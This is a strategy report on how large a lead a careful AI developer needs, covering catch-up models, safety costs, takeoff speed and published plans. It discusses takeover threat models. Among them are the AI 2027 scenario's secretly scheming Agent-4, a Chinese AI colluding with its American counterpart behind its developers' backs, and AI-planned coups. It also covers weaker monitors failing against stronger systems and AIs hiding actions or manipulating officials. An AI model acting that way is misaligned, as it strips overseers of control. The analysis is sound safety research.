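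Self-improvement could also begin and then stall. Suppose that two steps each account for half the computing power needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing needs to a tenth reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating them reduces the total by half, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt could shrink a lead, because the leader would reach the limit first and slow down while the follower was still improving quickly.

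### The same path, six months apart

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader did, including its self-improvement, six months later. The calendar lead stays at six months however fast both accelerate. The capability gap widens, because it equals the leader's progress over the latest six months, and that progress is larger in each successive half-year.

A scenario by Gan, the economist whose treaty model gave the catch-up times used earlier, shows how large this effect can be. His index of AI ability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and only about three of those months are spent on the second half of the index. The table below applies his formula to two followers that start six months behind and learn nothing from the leader.

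| Months into takeoff | Leader's index | Lead over a follower on the same path | Gap | Lead over a follower with equal chips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 6 months | 0.06 | 6 months | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 6 months | 0.10 | 4.0 months | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 6 months | 0.20 | 2.7 months | 0.11 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 6 months | 0.71 | 1.9 months | 0.39 |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower six months behind on the same path always has half as many chips as the leader. If the follower instead has as many chips as the leader, it starts with twice the computing power the leader had at the same level of ability. That advantage falls to about 25% by the end because the lag shortens. By then the follower is less than two months behind, but the capability gap is more than six times what it was at the start.

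So the view described earlier, that any gap will keep growing once AI does the research, may be right about the gap in capability but wrong about the gap in time. Amadori and colleagues quote a strong version of this view from a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Up to June 2026, the median leader on Epoch AI's index still held first place for only about seven weeks. Those later cycles have barely started, though, so the prediction could still come true.

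Self-improvement alone does not let the follower catch up if both sides improve in the same way. The follower must also skip the safety work that slows the leader, have more computing power than the leader had at the same stage, learn from the leader, or find a better method. A method that let the follower make the same progress twice as fast as the leader did would close a six-month lead in six months, unless the leader copied it or found its own.

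### How slowly the leader can afford to go

A careful developer that diverts resources to safety (a "safety tax") moves more slowly than a follower that does not. How much it can slow down depends on its lead and on how far it is from the end of takeoff. The calculation below is this report's own.

Suppose that the leader would need 12 more months at full speed. The follower is six months behind on the same path, does no safety work, and so needs 18. The leader has 18 months to do 12 months' work, and to avoid losing the race it must average at least

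12 / 18 = 67% of full speed.

The computing power this takes depends on how much additional chips speed up research. Gan assumes that research speed varies with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. The leader would then need (12/18)², or about 44%, of the computing power that full-speed research would use, and could move the other 56% to safety. If speed were proportional to computing power, the leader would need 67% and could move only a third.

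| Calendar lead | Minimum average speed | Computing power needed, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 88% | 78% |
| 4 months | 75% | 56% |
| 6 months | 67% | 44% |
| 8 months | 60% | 36% |

The 44% figure assumes a fixed stock of chips. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets the stock keep growing. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research then delays the end of takeoff from month 18 to month 22.1, compared with past month 25 if the stock is fixed. The delay is shorter because a leader that works slowly reaches the hard stages later, when it has more chips. At Gan's growth rate, the leader in the example would need only about 30% of the research share it would use at full speed.

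With these minimums, both developers would finish at the same time. To finish two months ahead, the leader must average 75% of full speed. A leader that has paused completely for four months has 14 months left to do 12 months' work, so it must average 86% from then on, which takes about 73% of full research computing power.

The minimum lead also rises if the follower is better equipped. In the table of Gan's scenario, a follower with equal chips completes its takeoff only 1.7 months after the leader, so the leader could delay by at most 1.7 months in total instead of six. A careful developer can't judge well how much it can slow down unless it knows how many chips its rival has as well as how far behind the rival is.

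### Catching a leader that stops

If the leader halts completely, the follower's own research and its learning from the leader determine how long the lead lasts. Gan's catch-up formula, given earlier, combines the two, and its derivation is short. With the leader standing still, the follower's own research (a) and diffusion (a share δ of the gap G) change the gap each month by

−a − δG.

The solution, starting from a gap of G₀, is

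G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and rearranging gives e^(δT) = 1 + δG₀/a. The ratio δG₀/a is u, diffusion relative to the follower's own research, so taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ.

Gan then compares T* with the calendar lead. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

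T* / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio grows with u and reaches 2 at u = 3.9, the case described earlier.

For example, suppose that the follower's own research adds one unit a month and that diffusion initially adds 3.9 units a month. If the lag is six months, the gap is 29.4 units. Diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month, so it adds less as the gap shrinks. After six months about 31% of the gap remains, and the follower needs six more months to close it, mostly through its own research.

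Diffusion helps a follower keep up while the leader is advancing, but a follower that depends on it has little to learn once the leader stops. Followers with more research capacity of their own are much harder to contain. The follower starts six months behind in each row of the next table.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
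|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 months |

The time in the last row is shorter than the six-month lag because the follower has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

A 10% cut in the follower's own research would add about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time, as would a 10% cut in the diffusion of the leader's methods to the follower. Halving that diffusion would raise the catch-up time to 14.9 months. A leader that guards its methods closely can therefore pause longer without losing its lead, unless a rival steals its model's weights.

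### Overtaking a leader that slows down

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps giving the follower something to learn from. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap changes by ν − a − δG each month, and it settles towards

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

If ν is at least a, the gap never closes completely. If ν is smaller, G* is negative and the follower overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes takeoff first. The threshold for overtaking is therefore a, the follower's own research speed without the help it gets from diffusion.

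In Gan's full scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of ability, so the leader's minimum speed is far lower than the 67% calculated above. Under the square-root rule, the leader can stay ahead with 13% squared, or about 1.7%, of the computing power it uses for full-speed research. Full-speed research takes half of its chips, so this is about 0.86% of the total. The earlier minimum, 44% of the computing power for full-speed research, would be 22% of the total, more than 25 times as much.

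The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the follower. The 67% calculation assumes that the follower would repeat the leader's path whatever the leader did. Gan assumes that most of the follower's progress depends on the leader, so when the leader slows, the follower slows too. Even in his scenario, the follower overtakes after about 20 months if the leader puts only 0.5% of its chips into research.

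Staying just ahead would also do little for containment. With 0.85% of its chips on research, the leader finishes at about month 47, just as the follower catches up, so it has no time to respond. With 5% on research and a quarter of its chips on safety, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months. At full speed, it never falls below 9.9 months.

The scenario also assigns each policy a chance of catastrophe, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk. With both developers racing, the total risk is 80%. A leader that puts 5% of its chips into research and 25% into safety reduces the risk to 41%, and the follower's system accounts for about three-quarters of that. This assumes that the first developer to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against it. If the leader cannot contain the follower's project and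 it runs to completion, the risk under the same policy is 86%.

Gan's treaty paper is a single-author working paper. Its 12-month catch-up time, six-month lag, 18-month takeoff and risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements or Gan's own assumptions. The follower's 13% research speed is derived from those inputs, so a shorter catch-up time would imply a much stronger follower and a higher minimum speed. The derivation holds for any values, but the 0.86% figure should carry little weight in a real decision.

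### How strong the feedback is now

Whether either developer is near an explosion depends on how strong the self-improvement loop is today, while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this strength by multiplying the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better software on AI ability. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates on its own.

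The paper sets the return to research at 1. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of how software affects ability, which imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capabilities index. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, each extra point would then have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, roughly 60% of what the loop needs.

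A loop of that strength still speeds up research. Each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, and the whole series adds up to about 2.4 times the original gain. Over the long run, a developer that used its AI systems fully in research would progress about 2.4 times as fast as one that did not use them there at all, if their staff and chips grew at the same rate.

This could be a large part of the safety tax. Suppose a careful leader kept its AI systems out of its own research because it did not yet trust them, while a reckless follower used its systems for everything. At 2.4 times the leader's speed, the follower would close a six-month lead in a little over four months. Closing the lead would take longer in practice, because the full gain takes time to build up and few careful companies would give up AI help entirely. The leader could use its systems under supervision and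 lose only part of the gain.

The 9% estimate is weak because it rests on reports by engineers, who may misjudge their own productivity. The reported gains that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.4-fold to twofold in a METR survey of technical workers, up to roughly fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. They say the sizes are hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

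Other signs point to rapid growth in the use of AI, but they don't measure the pace of research or how much faster the companies' models are improving. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that Anthropic's systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. GPT-6 still fails some research tasks, including some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

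Like Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They also point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could miss a great deal of automation. A careful developer might therefore not learn that a rival had crossed the threshold until the rival released its next model, and by then the careful developer could already have lost part of its lead.

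## How takeoff speed changes what a lead is worth

A six-month lead at the start of takeoff could grow into complete dominance or remain a slight advantage, depending partly on how long the takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He compared these durations with the usual gap between rival projects in past technology races, which ran from a few months to a few years.

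If takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly finish takeoff before the second one starts, so a lead of one month is worth as much as a lead of five years. If it is slow, several projects go through takeoff together, and none is ever far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Bostrom thought either could happen in a moderate takeoff.

Leads in 2026 run from about seven weeks to eight months, and most current forecasts put takeoff at somewhere between several months and a few years. Bostrom's comparison of lead with takeoff length is least conclusive in this moderate range. Projects can have very unequal abilities even when their takeoffs overlap. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a follower six months behind has covered only 29% of the range of ability when the leader finishes.

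### Why a gradual takeoff could still have a winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputed the common inference from cases like these that a gradual takeoff is safe from domination because no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined. He accepted, for the sake of argument, a forecast he had heard from Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

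He starts with history, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany's army of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating all the armies of 1910 combined, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If history runs ten times faster, the 30 years shrink to three, and at 100 times they shrink to just under four months.

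Kokotajlo's second step explains how one project could get that far ahead. Each project can use every public innovation plus the ones it has kept to itself, so the project with the largest private stock leads, even if its rivals together invent far more. He expected such a stock to last because spies and leakers are people working in ordinary institutions and would not become 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one company.

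He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A project with an aligned system might use that ability for containment, for example by helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

His example overstates what a short lead is worth. He imagines a leader whose one-year lead narrows to six months halfway through takeoff, and equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. To reach his 30-year threshold, a six-month lead needs a speed-up of at least 60 times, a four-month lead needs 90, and the seven-week lead typical at the frontier needs more than 200.

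### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from about January 2021, Kokotajlo himself pointed out a worse problem. He had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compares two rival projects to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas private. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows a little, and the time between them shrinks a lot.

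Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. Research then becomes about ten times as fast. Public sources now give both projects 900 ideas a year, the leader adds 100 of its own, and the rival adds 50. After two years, the leader's advantage has doubled to 200 ideas. But the rival now gains 950 ideas a year, so the leader is only about two and a half months ahead.

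Faster progress during takeoff gives the leader little advantage. It cuts the lead needed for dominance from 30 years to three, but it also shrinks the lead from any fixed stock of private ideas by the same factor. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

He still believed that a 30-year lead would have been enough since the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common today. He thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader objected that the flaw changed the conclusion only slightly, he replied that it led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because it makes domination unlikely to the extent that many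 projects share in the progress. He agreed with another reader that secrets may leak more slowly than technology advances, and guessed that domination is probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

The second car on the ramp in the previous section represents a follower that repeats the leader's path by its own efforts. When the leader depends on publicly available progress, that progress helps both developers, like a wind behind both cars. Frontier companies now publish less of their research than they once did, which moves them towards the first case, but distillation and hiring move them back towards the second case.

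### Whether the runner-up can resist

Christiano has a different reason to expect that nobody will dominate. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that already provides almost as much military capability. In *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on Issawiki, Issa Rice infers from this that runners-up with nearly as capable systems could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the winner's current level, though the winner would have moved on by then. If Rice is right, a careful follower could resist a reckless leader's system without catching up, and a reckless follower could resist a careful leader in the same way.

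Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejects the idea that having almost as much technology means having almost as much power. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery humans have and nowhere near 10% of the impact. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes, unlike the first AlphaFold. In his most relevant example, an AI has reason to strike if it can hide everything it is doing from its operators, but reason to wait if it can hide only 95%. Two systems that differ by this much may be only hours apart in development.

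Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers optimise AI for it, so AI's usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes a particular relation between technology and impact without showing why AI would follow it.

The best way to measure a lead depends on how power grows with ability. If power rises smoothly with ability, the capability gap determines how well a runner-up can resist. If a decisive ability appears at a threshold, the leader alone has it for exactly as long as its calendar lead, however narrow the capability gap. A three-week lead would then be plenty for an action that takes one week but too short for one that takes two months.

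Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less about countries than about companies. Christiano said that a major world power could well pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo answered that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined AI systems taking over their company, which then captures the US government through lobbying and activism.

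Both men could also be partly right. Rice describes a gradual takeoff that turns abrupt once systems pass some level of general ability. Rice also quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, who expects any fast takeoff to begin in a world already transformed by strong AI. Several developers would then have powerful systems when the abrupt phase began, but one would still enter it first.

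### Three months in takeoffs of different lengths

Gan's capability index runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at its end. In his 18-month takeoff, the index reaches 0.5 at about month 15, so when a leader with a three-month lead reaches 1, a follower on the same path is at about 0.5.

In a longer takeoff, everything may slow in proportion, including the growth in chips, which stretches the curve without changing its shape. Alternatively, computing power may keep doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, but contribute less to research progress. The table applies his formula to both cases.

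| Length of takeoff | Stretched curve: gap from a three-month lead | Stretched curve: lead needed for a gap of half the range | Same chip growth: gap from a three-month lead | Same chip growth: lead needed for a gap of half the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 51% | 2.9 months | 51% | 2.9 months |
| 36 months | 33% | 5.8 months | 42% | 4.1 months |
| 10 years | 13% | 19.5 months | 39% | 4.7 months |

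On the stretched curve, a three-month lead is worth about four times as much in an 18-month takeoff as in a ten-year one. With undiminished chip growth the difference is small, because even the ten-year takeoff spends most of its time near the bottom of the range and then ends quickly. That case is hard to believe, since twenty doublings would multiply computing power a millionfold. But it shows that the total length of a takeoff can mislead, because the value of a lead at the end depends on how steep the last few months are.

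The index is also a scale that Gan devised. Half of it might separate a system that can design a working defence from one that cannot, or that gap might matter much less.

### Less time to use a larger gap

A fast takeoff can turn a three-month lead into a large gap in capability, but the leader still has only three months to act in the outside world. Software patches can take longer than that to reach most machines, and even the fastest vaccine trials have taken longer. By the time the rival's AI reaches the level the leader's had three months earlier, the leader's AI may be far more capable and still have none of its defences in place.

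As takeoff speeds up, the leading company also has less time to test each of its own systems. Suppose it tests them at every tenth of Gan's index, and each round of tests takes a month. In the 18-month takeoff, the first tenth takes six months, which leaves plenty of time for tests, but from the sixth onwards each tenth takes less than a month. If the leader can train its next system while it tests the last, waiting for results delays it by about two months. If it has to stop training during each round, the pauses in the second half alone add five months. A three-month lead would cover only the shorter delay.

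On the stretched curve, the pressure eases quickly as takeoff lengthens:

| Length of takeoff | Time for the last tenth of the range | Rival's index two months after reaching 0.50 | Index of a monitoring system three months older than the finished system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10 days | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 36 months | 20 days | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 66 days | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The third column shows how far the rival advances during the two months it takes to test and install a defence. In the fastest case, the rival covers another quarter of the range and may have outgrown the defence before it is ready. The last column concerns defences that use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones and protect important computers from them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes these as the most practical ways to prevent a takeover. A monitor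 that is three months old at the end of an 18-month takeoff has half the index of the system it watches. Forethought expects these defences to work less well when abilities rise quickly. It also thinks slower takeoffs help institutions by giving them advance warning and time to use AI labour that people can still control.

Faster AI also does little to shorten the time approvals take, which Yudkowsky calls bureaucratic time, as opposed to technology time. An AI could avoid this delay only by getting round the bureaucracy, perhaps by manipulating officials, and he warns against teaching that skill to any system its developers want to keep under control.

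Political decisions are slow even after a shock. Christiano expects that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives, strange events will already have alarmed everyone. Yudkowsky replies that governments alarmed by COVID-19 still let regulators keep their usual pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. A lead of a few months helps little if the leader needs a new law or treaty to use it.

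The value of a lead also depends on how quickly AI ability turns into physical technology. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests measuring takeoff by the pace of fields such as robotics, materials and batteries after AI automates all the scientists' thinking. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. Cotra says that if a six-month lead in AI amounted to a centuries-long lead in weapons, it would probably give a country a decisive strategic advantage.

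But she adds that on this view physical technology barely improves during the software explosion. A leader at that point would have far better designs than its rivals but roughly the same factories. If its first new defences took four months to build and its rival were three months behind, the rival's AI would reach the leader's present ability a month before the leader could deploy anything. The leader would still be three months ahead in building defences.

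On the slow view, AI can greatly speed up its own improvement only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and running the chip supply chain. People outside the companies would see the change coming, and a lead would depend on factories as much as on models. Even then, Cotra expects only a few years between automated science and a world full of unrecognisable technology.

### When the reckless developer is first

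In a fast takeoff, whatever makes a lead valuable to a careful developer also makes it valuable to a reckless one. One of Kokotajlo's two reasons for studying decisive advantages was that a misaligned system inside the leading project might use the advantage itself.

Pausing for safety also loses more ground in a fast takeoff. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead in the 18-month case, and the reckless one follows the same path without learning from it. Without a pause, the careful developer would finish half the range ahead. If it stops for four months to test its systems, it is a quarter of the range behind when the reckless developer finishes. If the path takes ten years, the same pause moves the careful developer from 13% ahead to 5% behind, which leaves it a much better chance of resisting whatever the reckless developer has built.

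Forethought also judges that a rapid, software-driven takeoff makes it more likely that a single laboratory or government gains a decisive advantage. A careful developer that keeps its lead through a fast takeoff may be able to stop every later project, but one in second place may have no way to stop the leader. A slower takeoff makes both outcomes less likely, so people who doubt that the most careful company will lead have reason to prefer it.

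Theft could change who is in front. Weights stolen three months before the end of the 18-month takeoff would be behind the leader's final system by half the range the takeoff covers, unless the thief kept scaling while the leader paused. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if a company soon trained a system able to replace human AI researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

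### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

Forecasts became much shorter in November 2026, after METR reported on a study of Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

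Five days later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, a company would rather have this system and no human researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eleven months before the new forecast, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did.

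Those forecasts are of when takeoff starts or ends, but what a lead is worth depends on the time between. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's forecasts published in 2026 have medians of 9 to 18 months for the stretch he models. Their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters also think a very slow takeoff is possible. In a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues also use, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

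Other writers have moved in the same direction, with more reservations. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November), Patel (2026) expects automated AI research to fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (18 November), Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, long associated with gradual takeoff, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

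A slower forecast depends on how quickly AI learns different research skills. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post also dated 18 November, adapts the AI Futures model by separating two kinds of judgement. AI can practise predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, because the answer comes back quickly. Learning whether a better test score reflects real value is much harder. If AI improves at the second skill a sixth as fast as at the first, the model has AI surpassing top experts in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if it improves at both equally fast. This one uncertain assumption moves the forecast by 20 months, several times the length of most leads.

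The evidence behind the November forecasts is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report because it could have helped competitors. Cotra, though alarmed, said the debate most urgently needed far more concrete, higher-quality evidence.

The value of the same lead varies widely across the forecasts. On Gan's curve, a follower seven weeks behind would trail by 53% of the range when the leader finished a nine-month takeoff, and by 35% when it finished an 18-month one. At the forecasters' 90th percentiles, the gap would be 18% for a 3.6-year takeoff and 5% for a 15.5-year one.

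## Estimates from optimists and pessimists

Published estimates of the lead that careful developers need range from about a month to about ten years, and some writers think no lead would be enough. All are judgements, because nobody has yet had to contain a system capable of taking over. Several are actually estimates of how much lead time a developer is likely to have, combined with the author's guess about how well things would go with that much time.

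### How a small lead could grow

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, argued that a lead of several months for a careful company could put the world in a very good position even if other safety efforts went badly. He compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill every racer. Careful developers must move fast enough that a rival's system cannot overpower them, but slowly enough to avoid setting off a mine themselves.

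He reasons that the leader can use its first months to gain more. It would run large numbers of its first roughly human-level systems on alignment research and on tests of how dangerous AI is. If the research succeeds, rivals may adopt the methods, provided they are cheap. If it fails, the tests may still produce demonstrations alarming enough to make governments and rivals slow down. The same systems could help the company guard its secrets and help governments find dangerous projects. Aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

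A leader's early work extends its lead only if it changes what other people do. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its demonstrations persuade the follower to slow to three-quarters of its former pace. If the leader keeps its own pace, its lead grows to seven months after a year and ten months after two. If the demonstrations persuade nobody and only the leader slows to three-quarters of its pace, the follower catches up after 16 months.

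Karnofsky sees no reason to put the chance above 50% that AI will quickly become very powerful relative to its supervisors. Even if only months separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones, he thinks those months could be enough for a great deal of work. He thinks attackers could plausibly have a large advantage, but he would not assume so by default. He also thinks things could go well without any single decisive act.

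He is less optimistic about other developers. Even if making a system safe took only 10% more effort, he would find the situation nerve-racking, because so many developers might skip that extra effort. He calls helping a careful company stay competitive the trickiest and potentially most harmful of his proposals, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether its leaders will stay careful. He has disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

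### Two months in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) gives a more detailed story of a small lead. In one ending, "race", a misaligned American system kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, "slowdown", people keep control, although the leader starts only two months ahead of China.

The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's system Agent-4 produces a year's worth of improvements in AI methods every week. At that rate, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 off.

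The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English, so researchers can read its thoughts and catch it plotting. It makes AI research 20 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December the two companies have systems of similar ability, so OpenBrain has used up its entire lead.

OpenBrain recovers because it has more chips. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent. By February 2028, its newest system speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. A company acting alone could not have recovered this way.

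By summer both sides have superintelligent systems, and only the American one is aligned. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, contacts its American counterpart without its developers' knowledge and admits that it does not care about China. It wants resources for its own projects and would accept resources in space. The American system is stronger, so it gets most of those resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest.

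Neither system trusts the other, so they design a third whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. They do not have to find every old chip, because once most chips enforce the treaty, anyone breaking it would have to win a civil war. The Chinese government believes it has signed an ordinary peace treaty, but in 2030 a coup planned by the AI systems overthrows it.

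In this story, the leader only has to be strong enough that the other side prefers a smaller share to a fight. Containment doesn't require a lead large enough to destroy the misaligned system, but the leader does need an aligned system of its own. OpenBrain has one by January 2028, about three months after the vote. If the alignment work had taken six months longer, OpenBrain would have had no trustworthy system to negotiate for it by July.

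Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not recommend this course. They say the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and depends partly on luck, though they think slowing down was a better choice than racing. They have also questioned whether a leader would be even two months ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with two strong rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026.

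### Greenblatt's plans

The planning figures in the six-month example come from a framework Greenblatt published in October 2025. Each plan in the framework assumes a different amount of political will, which determines how much time there is for safety work.

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety, with a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
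- Plan C: a willing leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months, then makes a quick and possibly "janky" handoff.
- Plan D: the company as a whole is unwilling to slow down. A small team inside it has almost no lead time and little computing power, and tries to get useful safety research done and prepare a handoff that might be safe.
- Plan E: almost nobody is trying, so the priority is to create political will.

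He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. Extra time cannot explain all of the difference, because the plans also differ in how much people cooperate and how much they invest in safety. If a company gained ten years but used them as Plan E's companies would, it might be in nearly as much danger as before.

Plan A's ten years don't require anyone to be ten years ahead of a rival, because everyone slows down together. Plan C is the only plan in which the time for safety comes entirely from one company's lead over its competitors. That lead is two to nine months, which is close to the range of leads that exist today. A company seven weeks ahead of its nearest American rival would fall just short of the two-month minimum.

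Greenblatt nonetheless thinks people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. *Ten people on the inside* describes what Plan D might look like, with about ten worried employees working on a minimal budget. It argues that they could still reduce the risk substantially, and suggests drawing on the many more worried people outside the company. It also predicts that if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, some will be at least as careless as the one it describes. A Plan C leader would probably have to contain a system from one of those companies.

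### When a lead only sets a deadline

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the leading developer cannot remove the danger by holding back, however large its lead. Chips are widespread and methods keep improving, so weaker and weaker developers become able to build a system that could destroy the world. He guesses that two years after the leader can do this, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that the leader must use an aligned system to stop the others first, which is the "pivotal act" described at the start. His usual example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips, which he offers to show how much power is needed, not as an actual plan.

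Yudkowsky thinks any system capable of such an act could also kill everyone if it were misaligned, so the leader would have to align it correctly on the first attempt that mattered. Two years is longer than any lead measured in 2026, but he doubts that researchers could learn enough in that time. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing only methods that work reliably.

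A similar deadline follows from a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky quotes. If the effective computing power available to developers grows fourfold or more each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources can create the same danger within one to two years. In general, if effective computing power grows by a factor g each year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's resources needs

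ln(k) / ln(g) years

to reach the leader's present level. With fourfold growth, a developer with a thousandth of the resources needs about five years. Cutting a rival's resources to a quarter buys one more year, so even severe restrictions give the leader only a modest delay.

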